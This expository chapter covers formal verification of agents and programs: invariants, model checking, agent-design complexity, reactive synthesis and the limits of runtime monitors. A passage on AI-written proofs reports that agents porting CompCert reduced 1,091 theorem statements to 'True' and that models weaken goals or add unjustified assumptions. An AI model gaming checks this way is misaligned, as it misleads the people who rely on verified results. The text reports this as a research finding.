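For delivery, the ranking function is (4 − p) + j, the number of cells still to cross plus the number of blocks still possible. It starts at 4 + 2 = 6. A loaded robot attempts an outward move at every step. If the move succeeds, p rises by 1, and if the passer-by blocks it, j falls by 1, so the total falls by 1 either way. The total cannot go below zero, so the robot delivers its parcels within 6 attempts.

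A request that arrives while the robot is out has to wait for the robot to return. Here the battery level serves as a ranking function, because every attempt uses one unit and the robot gets home before the battery runs out. The return takes at most 10 attempts and the next delivery takes at most 6 more, so no request waits for more than 16 attempts.

Both arguments depend on the safety proof. The ranking function falls with each attempt, but a robot with a flat battery can't make an attempt, so the designer has to know that there is always enough charge for the next one.

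### Why the number of blocks needs a limit

The first section showed that the robot's battery can run out if the designer assumes only that the passer-by eventually steps aside. This assumption sets no limit on the number of blocks, so j has no starting value and neither proof can begin. A bigger battery doesn't solve this. With 100 units, the robot can survive at most 92 blocks on a trip, but the assumption allows 93.

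Reading the gauge doesn't help either. A robot could stop with one unit left and wait, since waiting uses none, but if it never risks that unit, it may never deliver. Under this assumption, no policy can guarantee both requirements.

If the battery never ran out, the designer could still prove that the delivery would eventually happen. The distance 4 − p never increases on the way out, and the assumption guarantees that it eventually decreases. The proof would give no deadline, because the passer-by could take any length of time to move.

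Some planning tools rely on assumptions of this kind. Tumato, which Vermaelen and Holvoet describe in *LTL Semantics for Tumato*, computes a complete policy offline from a list of actions, safety rules and goals. For each action, the designer lists the normal effect and any alternatives, such as a robot failing to pick up an object. Tumato ensures that the safety rules hold for every listed outcome, and produces no policy if it cannot. For reaching goals, however, it assumes that an action repeated often enough will have its normal effect. This works well when a failed attempt has no lasting effect. If each failure drains the battery, the designer also has to add a limit on failures to the model.

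### Letting a computer search every state

A computer can prove the robot safe without being given an invariant. In model checking, a program determines whether a finite model meets a requirement, usually written in temporal logic, by exploring every state the model can reach. It begins with the starting state, lists every possible next state, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

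Under the shuttle, the corridor robot can reach only 28 of the 330 situations counted in Section 2: 12 on the way out, 15 on the way home (including the moment of arrival, before the charger has refilled the battery), and one waiting at the charger. None of them has an empty battery away from the charger, which completes the safety proof. The set of 28 is also an invariant, since it contains the starting state and no step leads out of it.

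When a requirement fails, the model checker returns a counterexample. For a safety property this is a finite path. If the designer had fitted a 9-unit battery, one counterexample would be, in pairs of cell and battery level:

(0,9), (0,8), (0,7), (1,6), (2,5), (3,4), (4,3), (3,2), (2,1), (1,0)

The passer-by blocks the robot twice at the start, and it goes flat one cell from home.

Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property. In a model with finitely many states, such a run must revisit some of them, so the counterexample can be a path that ends in a loop. Suppose the robot's battery never runs out and the passer-by can block the robot any number of times. The model checker could then return the path from cell 0 to cell 2, followed by a loop in which the passer-by keeps blocking the robot in cell 2. The designer can change the agent or add a fairness assumption that excludes the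 loop.

Searching for loops is harder than searching for bad states. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, note that tools which handle large sets of states at once need a nested calculation to find loops, which is often infeasible. For a safety property, a simple search forwards from the start or backwards from the bad states is enough. The hard part is specifying which finite paths, called bad prefixes, count as violations. A device that recognises all of them can be doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. Kupferman and Vardi showed that recognising at least one bad prefix of every violating run is enough, and that for naturally written requirements this takes no more computation than the usual method.

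Their examples of unnatural requirements contain hidden contradictions. One such requirement would be "at every step, either the battery is charged or at the next step the robot both is and is not in cell 0". The second option is impossible, so an empty battery violates the requirement immediately, but a tool that misses the contradiction reports the violation one step later.

The main limit on model checking is the number of states. Adding the previous section's twenty doors raises the number of reachable states from 28 to about 29 million, and adding forty raises it to about 31 trillion. Tools reduce the work by handling many states together as a single formula, or by leaving out details that do not affect the requirement. For example, if the doors never block the robot, the designer can drop them and return to 28 states. Many real systems are still too large to check with these methods.

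Kupferman and Vardi contrast model checking with proofs by hand, which depend less on the number of states but need far more help from the user. In the corridor example, with L moves from the charger to the delivery point and at most J blocks per trip, the same invariant argument shows that a battery of 2L + J units is enough. This proof covers corridors of every length, whereas a model checker has to examine each length separately. For programs with unlimited memory, no procedure can settle every case, as a later section explains.

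### Proving what the agent chooses

The robot's proofs rely on exact rules for the corridor and the passer-by, but nobody can write such rules for a collapsed building or a busy road. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues consider a full proof about an autonomous system and its real surroundings impossible. They propose proving properties of the agent's choices instead.

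The systems they study have two parts. A control system handles continuous movement, and a separate program, the rational agent, makes the high-level decisions. This program stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, so a model checker can inspect them. In temporal logic, □ means "at every future moment", ◇ means "at some future moment" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues add B for "the agent believes". They then replace the usual requirements as follows:

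- Safety changes from □¬bad to □B¬bad. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, the designer proves that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.
- Liveness changes from ◇good to ◇B good. The designer proves that the agent eventually believes that the good thing has happened.

To check such a requirement, they first work out from the agent's program what information it can receive. A model checker then explores what the program does with every possible combination of that information, so the designer doesn't have to assume anything about how the world behaves. The model checker can run the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model, which is slower but avoids errors in the simplification. In a search-and-rescue example, the requirement is that a robot that believes it has found a trapped person must eventually either believe the person is free or intend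 to free them.

The resulting guarantee covers the agent's decisions but not their effects. Suppose the corridor robot had a battery gauge and a rule never to move outwards unless it believed that b ≥ p + j + 2. The designer could prove that it follows this rule whatever the gauge shows. Now suppose the battery is worn and holds only 8 units when the gauge shows 10. If the passer-by blocks the robot twice, the battery goes flat in cell 2 on the way home, while the gauge still shows the 2 units the robot needs to get there. The robot never chose anything it believed to be unsafe, so the proof is still correct. The liveness guarantee has the same limitation. A robot that loses its parcel in cell 3 without noticing will reach cell 4 and believe that it has made the delivery.

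Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is weaker than the formula. The formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad happens. The shuttle has no beliefs about its battery, so it satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula.

A proof about the whole system also depends on assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues point out that these are often hidden so deep in a model that its users, and sometimes its makers, do not see them. Their method keeps the assumptions separate. If engineers can show that the agent is right whenever it believes that nothing bad is happening, then a proof that it always believes this (□B¬bad) also proves that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). They can test the gauge without repeating the proof about the program. The guarantee is also useful where an agent replaces a human pilot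 or operator, because engineers can ask whether it makes the decisions a person would make with the same information.

### The falling cost of proofs

For decades, proofs about real software took too much work for most designers. A well-known example is the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the central program through which all others use the hardware). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day per line of code. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the effort at about 22 person-years. People wrote the proof by hand and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

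Language models can now write proofs like these. The proof assistant checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, and the work took 102 days, including building the framework for the proof. If both worked full-time every day, that comes to about 0.03 person-days per line of kernel code, roughly a sixteenth of the figure for seL4.

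The two projects did not prove the same things, so the comparison is only rough. The xv6 proof covers the compiled machine code running on several processor cores at once, including what happens when the power fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also contributed much expertise. They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate steps, and their prompts were about three times as long as the resulting paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 in the process.

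Their central theorem, which has the same form as the robot's battery proof, is that every step the machine can take maintains the kernel's invariants. From this they derived results about what a user sees. For example, if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. These are all safety properties, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does print, but they have not yet proved liveness properties, such as the guarantee that every process keeps making progress.

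For smaller programs, the cost has fallen to about a dollar per theorem. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a benchmark of 1,007 competition programs with precise specifications. The agents proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model proved 13.95% of the programs correct on its first attempt, but it used a different verification tool and could not revise its proofs.

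The agents also had to find the invariants. One program reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from the end of the original to the end of the result. Starting from 123, it passes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The agent's invariant was that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. The agent had not seen the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same condition.

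AI agents have also proved termination, which is a liveness property. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. One routine fills an array with pseudo-random numbers and discards any that are too large, with no obvious limit on how many it might discard. An agent wrote a 1,400-line proof that the routine terminates in less than an hour. The generator scrambles a finite internal state reversibly, so it must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains a run of zeros, which the routine accepts, so the array is full after enough cycles. The cycles may be astronomically long, so the proof gives no useful limit on the running time.

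Early in the project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of one algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review, and verification cost a few dollars per line of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

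A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one the designer wanted. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *CompCert4Lean*, where one expert directed AI agents to move CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof assistant to another. Although the software had compiled without errors, the first review of the translation found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove. The work took about six weeks in total, compared with about three person-years for the first version of CompCert, whose developers had to invent the proofs that the agents could adapt.

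Ho and colleagues likewise found that models still try to cheat by weakening a goal or adding an unjustified assumption, so people have to review the theorem statements carefully. For mathematics, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof assistant Lean, recommends testing AI-generated code before relying on it. Such checks can take more computation than writing the proofs. In the CompCert project, reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and statements took about 59% of the recorded model usage, while the main round of proof writing took about 27%.

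## Can a designer find out whether a safe or successful agent exists?

Under the shuttle program, a 9-unit battery can run out one cell from home. The designer can look for a program that avoids this or fit a bigger battery. The right choice depends on whether such a program exists.

Wooldridge (2000), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Design Problems*, posed the general question. Given an environment and a task, is there an agent that is certain to carry out the task there? He and Paul Dunne then studied how hard it is to answer. In their model, the agent may base each action on the whole history so far, and it has to succeed on every run that the environment allows. (Checking a program that already exists is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

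### Achieving and maintaining

Wooldridge singled out achievement tasks, in which the agent must reach one of a set of goal states, and maintenance tasks, in which it must never enter any of a set of bad states. Leuştean (2024), in *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, explains both as games in which the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses the result. The agent wins an achievement game by forcing play into a goal state, and wins a maintenance game if the environment can't force play into a bad state.

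A maintenance task is a safety property, since nothing can undo a visit to a bad state. An achievement task is a very simple liveness property, satisfied once the agent reaches the goal. A liveness property such as "every request is eventually delivered" is more demanding because it requires the agent to succeed repeatedly.

A battery of 7 units is enough for the corridor robot to make one safe delivery, but serving every request takes 10. With 7 units, the robot at worst makes six attempts, reaches cell 4 with 1 unit left, and waits there forever without going flat. With 9 units, the passer-by can block the first two attempts of every trip, which leaves 7 units for a round trip of 8 moves. The robot could turn back early, recharge and try again, but the passer-by could then block it the same way. No program can therefore serve every request with 9 units, so the designer should fit the 10-unit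 battery.

Defining maintenance as "never enter a bad state" can also be too strict. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, by Baral, Eiter and colleagues, gives the example of a customer service department that tries to keep its inbox empty. Each new message breaks the condition "always empty", and a flood of messages could break even "always eventually empty" however hard the department works. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, k-maintainability, under which the agent must restore the condition within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere for that long.

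### A world with six states

*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) illustrates the design problem with an environment that has six states, e0 to e5, and four actions. Some actions have several possible results. The agent may not perform the same action twice, so its options in a state depend on how it got there. For example, action α2 leads from e2 to e3, but an agent that reached e2 by performing α0 and then α2 can't perform α2 again.

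The task is to get from e0 to e2. An agent with four rules can do it:

- in e0, perform α1
- in e1, perform α0
- in e3, perform α0
- in e5, perform α2

The agent cannot control which result an action has, so it needs a rule for every state it might reach before the goal. It never passes through e4 before the goal, so it needs no rule for that state. The rules use three different actions, and the agent can perform each only once, so it reaches the goal after at most three actions. The designer also has to check that no run passes through both e1 and e3 before the goal, because the agent would then need to perform α0 twice.

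### No limit on the number of steps

In this small world, a designer can find the answer by checking every possibility. But no procedure can find it for every environment if runs have no maximum length and the environment's response can depend on the whole history.

To see why, take any computer program and build an environment around it with two states, "running" and "stopped", and a single action, "continue". After the agent's nth action, the environment simulates the first n steps of the program and moves permanently to "stopped" if the program has stopped by then. The agent's goal is to reach "stopped". The agent has no choices to make, so a successful agent exists exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

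But if a successful agent exists, the designer can eventually find out. Suppose an agent reaches the goal on every run, and each run ends when it does. The runs form a tree that branches finitely many ways at each step and has no infinite path. By König's lemma, such a tree is finite, so the agent always succeeds within some fixed number of actions. The designer can therefore check whether any agent is certain to succeed within 1 action, then within 2, and so on. This search ends if a successful agent exists, but may go on forever if none does. Problems with such a one-sided procedure are called recursively enumerable.

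The maintenance problem is not even recursively enumerable. Let "stopped" now be the bad state, so that a safe agent exists exactly when the program never stops. A procedure that could confirm the existence of a safe agent whenever there is one would solve Turing's problem, because the designer could run it alongside the program and wait for one of them to finish. A finite tree of runs that all end at the goal is enough to confirm success, but no finite tree of runs can confirm that an agent stays safe forever. The designer can be sure of eventually getting an answer only when no safe agent exists, by finding a number of steps within which the environment can force any agent into a bad state.

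Repeated goals have the same problem. If the environment must be in "running" infinitely often, the answer is again yes exactly when the program never stops.

These results rule out a method that works for every environment, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular agent stays safe forever, as with the invariant b ≥ p + j for the shuttle.

### A limit on the number of steps

Many tasks have a time limit, which makes the problem decidable because there are only finitely many runs to consider. Wooldridge proved that if no run lasts longer than b actions, and b counts towards the size of the problem, then the achievement and maintenance problems are both PSPACE-complete. This means that they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes.

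The question has the form "is there a first action such that, for every response, there is a second action such that, for every response, …?" A program can answer it by exploring runs one at a time, keeping only the current run in memory, but there may be exponentially many runs. The two kinds of task are equally hard here because the limit gives the achievement task a deadline, so it is also a safety property.

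If each action has only one possible result, an agent amounts to a list of at most b actions. Deciding whether a safe or successful list exists is NP-complete, although the designer can easily check any given list by simulating it.

*The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* (Stewart, 2003) repaired a flaw in Wooldridge's definition of the limit and then examined whether the problems are easier in very small environments. For both achievement and maintenance tasks, the answer depends on the number of states and actions as follows.

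| | One action | Two or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Trivial | Trivial |
| Two states | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Three or more states | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With two states, one of them the goal, the agent only needs to plan for the history in which it hasn't reached the goal yet. It can therefore fix its list of actions in advance, which puts the problem in NP. With only one action, the agent has no choices, and the designer only needs to know whether some run fails. A single failing run proves that the answer is "no", so the problem is in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" has evidence that is quick to check.

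A world with only three states and two actions can be this hard because a history-dependent environment can respond differently to each sequence of actions, and thirty steps allow about a billion sequences. Stewart concluded that limiting the number of states and actions is the wrong way to make the problem tractable, and suggested restricting how the environment responds instead. He also considered runs of up to 2^b actions, because an agent usually has to stay safe for much longer than it takes to reach a goal. These longer runs make the non-trivial cases exponentially harder.

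### Agents with little memory

Even when a successful agent exists, it may be too large to build. Laurence and colleagues point out that its program can be exponentially long, because it may need a separate decision for each history. They therefore studied reactive agents, which look only at the current state, as the four-rule agent above does. A reactive agent needs only one table entry per state. Two bits can encode any of three actions, so the corridor robot's 330 entries fit into 660 bits.

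Restricting the search to reactive agents also makes it easier, at least in theory. The question becomes "is there a table such that every run succeeds?" Because it has one "is there" followed by one "every", it belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy described earlier. Laurence and colleagues proved that it is complete for that level, so it is probably easier than a PSPACE-complete problem but still intractable. If every action has only one result, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for agents with full memory. Both results also hold for agents that remember a fixed number of recent states and actions, and for "oblivious" agents that know only how many actions they have taken.

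The drawback is that a task may have a solution but no reactive one. If the corridor robot could sense only which cell it is in, it could not shuttle back and forth, because in cell 2 it would have to go right on the way out and left on the way back. If it also remembered its last action, it could do so by continuing in the same direction until it reached an end of the corridor.

### Two algorithms for finite models

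The problem is much easier if the designer can list all the states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The corridor qualifies because its states include the number of blocks the passer-by has left.

When every action in such a model has a single result, the designer has to find a route through a graph. This problem is NL-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a machine can solve with a logarithmic amount of working memory if it is allowed to guess. When actions can have several results, the designer has to find a plan that works whichever result occurs. The problem is then P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

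For a maintenance task, the designer shrinks a set of states:

1. Start with every state that is not bad.
2. Remove each state in which every action has at least one possible result outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

A safe agent exists exactly when the starting state survives. In each surviving state, the agent can take any action whose results all lie in the surviving set. This set is an invariant, so the algorithm produces a safety proof along with the agent. A runtime monitor can use the same set to block unsafe actions.

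For an achievement task, the designer grows a set:

1. Start with the goal states.
2. Add each state in which some action has all its possible results inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

A successful agent exists exactly when the set eventually includes the starting state. In each state, the agent takes the action that got that state into the set. This always leads to a state that was added in an earlier round, so the round number is a ranking function.

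The two algorithms mirror each other because, as *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) explains, if one player cannot force the play into some set from its current state, the other player can keep it out forever. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) therefore finds the safe states by growing the set of states from which the opponent can force a bad state, then keeping the rest. Both algorithms run in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model, according to *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019).

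In the corridor, the shrinking algorithm stops immediately. If we ignore the parcels, the robot can be in 132 situations away from the charger (4 cells, 11 battery levels and 3 possible numbers of remaining blocks). Twelve of them are bad because the battery is empty. The algorithm removes none of the other 120, because waiting uses no battery. For example, a robot in cell 3 with 1 unit of battery left is safe as long as it never moves again.

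The growing algorithm is more informative if the goal is to get back to cell 0. The first round adds the 10 situations in which the robot is in cell 1 with at least 1 unit and the passer-by has no blocks left. The second adds cell 1 with one block left and cell 2 with none, each with at least 2 units. The sixth adds cell 4 with two blocks left and at least 6 units, and later rounds add nothing. The set now contains 90 situations, exactly those with b ≥ p + j, so the algorithm has found the invariant that the designer had to think of in the previous section. In the remaining 30 situations with some charge, the robot can't be sure of getting home and can only guarantee safety by staying away from the charger forever.

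To find an agent that keeps delivering, the designer has to nest these calculations. The designer first finds the states from which the robot can force a delivery, then discards any delivery that leaves the robot unable to force a return and another delivery. The calculation then starts again with the deliveries that remain. With a 9-unit battery and requests that keep arriving, it would end with an empty set. For goals that must recur, *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* gives a running time proportional to the number of goals times the number of states times the number of transitions.

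All of these running times assume that the designer can list the states. Twenty doors, each open or closed, take twenty variables to describe but multiply the number of states by about a million. Baral and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for k-maintainability when the states are listed, but prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and so needs exponential time in the worst case, when variables describe the states instead.

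The algorithms also assume that the agent can see which state it is in. Laurence and colleagues state that reaching a goal while avoiding bad states is PSPACE-hard for an agent that sees nothing, even if the environment has no memory. Such an agent needs one sequence of actions that works for every state it might be in, so the designer must track sets of states. The robot's 330 situations form about 10⁹⁹ sets.

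### Building an agent from its specification

Designers often write their requirements as formulas in temporal logic instead of lists of goal and bad states. Reactive synthesis is the problem of constructing a program that satisfies such a formula whatever the environment does. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) defines realizability as the question of whether any such program exists. Realizability is therefore the agent design problem with a much richer language for describing the task.

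*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) is the classic work on the problem's complexity. For linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual language for such formulas, the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems whose running time can grow like 2^(2^n) with the length n of the formula. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. Most of the difficulty comes from turning the formula into a machine that keeps track of what the agent still has to do. The designer then has to solve a game on this machine, which can be doubly exponential in size. Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann (2018) write in *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* that the result discouraged researchers and that little happened for several decades. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) gives the same worst-case complexity for the version of the logic that considers only finite runs.

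A designer can reduce the computation by replacing "eventually" with a deadline of k steps, which turns the problem into a safety game. The designer can start with a small k and increase it until some agent can meet the deadline. For a delivery in the corridor, this happens at k = 6. If the search fails for some k, the designer doesn't know whether a larger k would work.

Another way is to restrict the formulas. The most popular restriction is Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1). *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives its standard form as an implication, with assumptions about the environment on the left and requirements on the agent on the right:

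(φ_init ∧ □φ_inv ∧ □◇φ₁ ∧ □◇φ₂ ∧ …) ⇒ (ψ_init ∧ □ψ_inv ∧ □◇ψ₁ ∧ □◇ψ₂ ∧ …)

Each side has a condition on the start, a condition on every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often (□◇). The corridor fits this pattern. The left side contains the passer-by's limit of two blocks per trip. The right side contains the battery requirement, which applies at every step, and the requirement that there be infinitely many moments with no request outstanding.

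*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes the GR(1) algorithm as three nested growing and shrinking calculations. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as proportional to n³mk, where n is the number of states in the game and m and k are the numbers of recurring conditions on the two sides. For 330 states, n³ is about 36 million, which a computer can handle easily. But n still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the twenty doors remain a problem.

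The implication also has a loophole, because it is true whenever its left side is false. Suppose the designer assumes that the passer-by gets through the corridor again and again. A robot can make this assumption false by parking in the way, and so satisfy the specification without delivering anything. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on synthesised robot controllers, points to synthesis methods that close the loophole by requiring the agent always to leave the environment a way to meet the assumptions made about it.

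## What can be settled by inspecting a program, and what only by watching it run?

The person who has to vouch for a program often did not write it. The program may be a downloaded app, a device driver or a trained controller. That person can inspect the program and accept or reject it before it runs (static analysis), watch it run and step in when necessary (a runtime monitor), or alter it beforehand so that it can't misbehave. The theory of what each method can achieve comes from computer security, where a requirement is called a policy. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the fullest account of this theory.

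### Inspection before the run

A static analysis must give a correct verdict on every program in finite time, so by definition it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. "The program halts within 100 steps" is one of them. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so the analysis can simulate it for 100 steps on every input of that length. If the only symbols are 0 and 1, this takes about 10³⁰ simulations. No computer could finish them in practice, but the policy is still decidable because the running time only has to be finite.

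Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a program eventually halts. It is also undecidable whether a program obeys the policy of never writing to the boot sector. The boot sector is the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up, and Hamlen and colleagues model it as 512 memory cells. Any program can be changed to do its work in other cells and then write to the boot sector as its last step. The new program breaks the policy if and only if the old one halts, so an analysis that could decide whether any program obeys the policy would also solve the halting problem.

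Yet a monitor can easily enforce this policy without predicting whether the program will ever write to one of the 512 cells, because it can stop the program just before it does.

### A monitor that can only stop the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it observes a single run, step by step, and can do nothing except end it. He showed that every such policy is a safety property, for these reasons:

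- The monitor observes only this run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. That excludes "does not leak the secret", which depends on other possible runs.
- The monitor doesn't know what comes next, and the run may end at any moment. It therefore can't let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it. If a beginning is unacceptable, all its continuations must be too.
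- The monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every unacceptable run must have an unacceptable finite beginning.

These unacceptable beginnings are the bad prefixes from the definition of safety.

Schneider specified such policies with security automata, machines that change state as the program acts and have no transition for a forbidden action. In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every action. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which allows every action except sending.

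In another example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. But a seller who takes the money and then halts still complies. No monitor of this kind can guarantee that payment leads to service, because that is a liveness property.

The same thing happens to the corridor robot with a 9-unit battery. In the worst case described earlier, it reaches cell 2 on its way home with 1 unit left, and moving to cell 1 would leave the battery empty. If a monitor halts it in cell 2, the robot meets its battery requirement forever but never delivers another parcel.

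### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

Not every safety property can be enforced in this way. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but stopping the program doesn't enforce it, because time passes and the person keeps waiting. Schneider noted that a monitor could enforce the limit if it were a number of program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

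*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. It compares two safety properties. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and the other requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can enforce the first by refusing logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce the second. If three ticks follow a request without a delivery, the policy has not yet been violated, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene, and it can't prevent the fourth tick, which violates the policy.

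A monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating run must have a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, and this prefix must end in an event the monitor can prevent. A program must be able to decide which finite beginnings are still acceptable, and the empty run must be acceptable. If a finite automaton describes the policy, a designer can check these conditions automatically, although the problem is PSPACE-complete.

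In the corridor, a monitor can refuse a move but can't prevent a block. Suppose the passer-by has blocked the 9-unit robot once, and it has come back as far as cell 1 with 1 unit left. If its next attempt succeeds, it is home. If the passer-by uses the second block, it goes flat. The violation happens at the block, so no monitor can enforce the battery requirement exactly. It has to enforce a stricter rule and refuse an attempt that might have succeeded. (A shield, which the next section covers, can intervene earlier and substitute a safe action.)

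### Monitors that can read the program

Schneider's monitors observe only what a program does. Hamlen and colleagues also gave the monitor the program's text. This makes it at least as powerful as static analysis, because it can run the analysis as soon as the program loads. But monitoring slows the program down, and it may interrupt a task halfway, leaving somebody to undo the completed part.

In 2000, Viswanathan equated the policies that monitors can enforce with the co-recursively enumerable ones. For such a policy, some procedure halts on every program that violates it and runs forever on every program that satisfies it. "Never writes to the boot sector" is such a policy, but "eventually halts" is not.

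Hamlen and colleagues proved the equivalence again in their own model. If a monitor can check every finite beginning of a run, a procedure can search all the finite beginnings a program can produce and halt when it finds one the monitor would reject. Conversely, if some procedure halts on every bad program, a monitor can run that procedure alongside the program, one step per event, and reject the program once the procedure halts.

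The second half of the proof guarantees that the monitor will detect a violation, but not that it will do so in time to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a service that lends a program a resource it cannot take back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after signaling that it has finished. A monitor can detect a violation when it happens, but by then two programs may have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the signal whenever the program might use the resource again, and determining that is as hard as the halting problem. The earlier theory did not distinguish between detecting the violation and preventing it, because both kinds of monitoring classify the same programs as good.

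What a monitor can enforce also depends on how it can intervene. A monitor that can only terminate programs can't enforce the policy that no program may terminate, even though that policy is co-recursively enumerable. The 2006 paper therefore corrected the earlier claim by showing that the class of co-recursively enumerable policies is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. It used rewriting to give a better characterisation.

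### Changing the program before it runs

Before a program runs, a rewriter turns it into a new program. The new program must satisfy the policy, and it must be equivalent to the original if the original already satisfied the policy. For the boot sector, the rewriter inserts a check before each step, which in effect puts the monitor inside the program.

Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and untrusted programs are allowed to list the directory. The policy is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor that compares the program with a second copy run without the file might wait forever for one of them to catch up, because the two may do the same things at different speeds.

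A rewriter changes the listing operation so that it leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it was given.

No rewriter can enforce "eventually halts", at least if equivalent programs must give the same outputs. Suppose a rewriter could turn every program into one that halts on every input, without changing the outputs of programs that already do. Number all programs, and let D be the program that takes a number n, rewrites program n, runs the result on n and adds 1 to its output. D always halts, so rewriting does not change its outputs. But if D is program number k, then on input k it returns 1 more than its rewritten version does, which contradicts their having the same outputs. Hamlen and colleagues prove a similar result for the policy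 "halts on at least one input".

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | No | No | Yes |
| Eventually halts on every input | No | No | No |

Hamlen and colleagues characterised the policies that monitors can enforce as those that are enforceable by rewriting and also co-recursively enumerable, meaning that some procedure halts on exactly the programs that violate the policy. For these policies, a monitor can check each beginning of a run before it lets the program continue. It compares the beginning with what the rewritten program does on the same input, and at the same time runs the procedure on the original program. If the rewritten program produces an equivalent beginning, the monitor accepts it, because everything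 the rewritten program does satisfies the policy. If the procedure halts first, the monitor stops the run. One of these must happen, because the procedure halts if the program violates the policy, and the program is equivalent to its rewritten version if it doesn't.

### Holding actions back

Schneider's restriction to safety properties depends on the monitor having only one response. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can withhold an action while the program continues as if it had happened, then let the action take place later.

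One of their policies, a liveness property, requires a program that does anything at all to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases the whole sequence. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, and the resulting empty run satisfies the policy. This is weaker than "enforcing liveness" suggests, because the monitor does not make the program perform the audit.

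The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Renewal properties include every safety property and any policy that treats a run as a series of transactions, each acceptable once complete.

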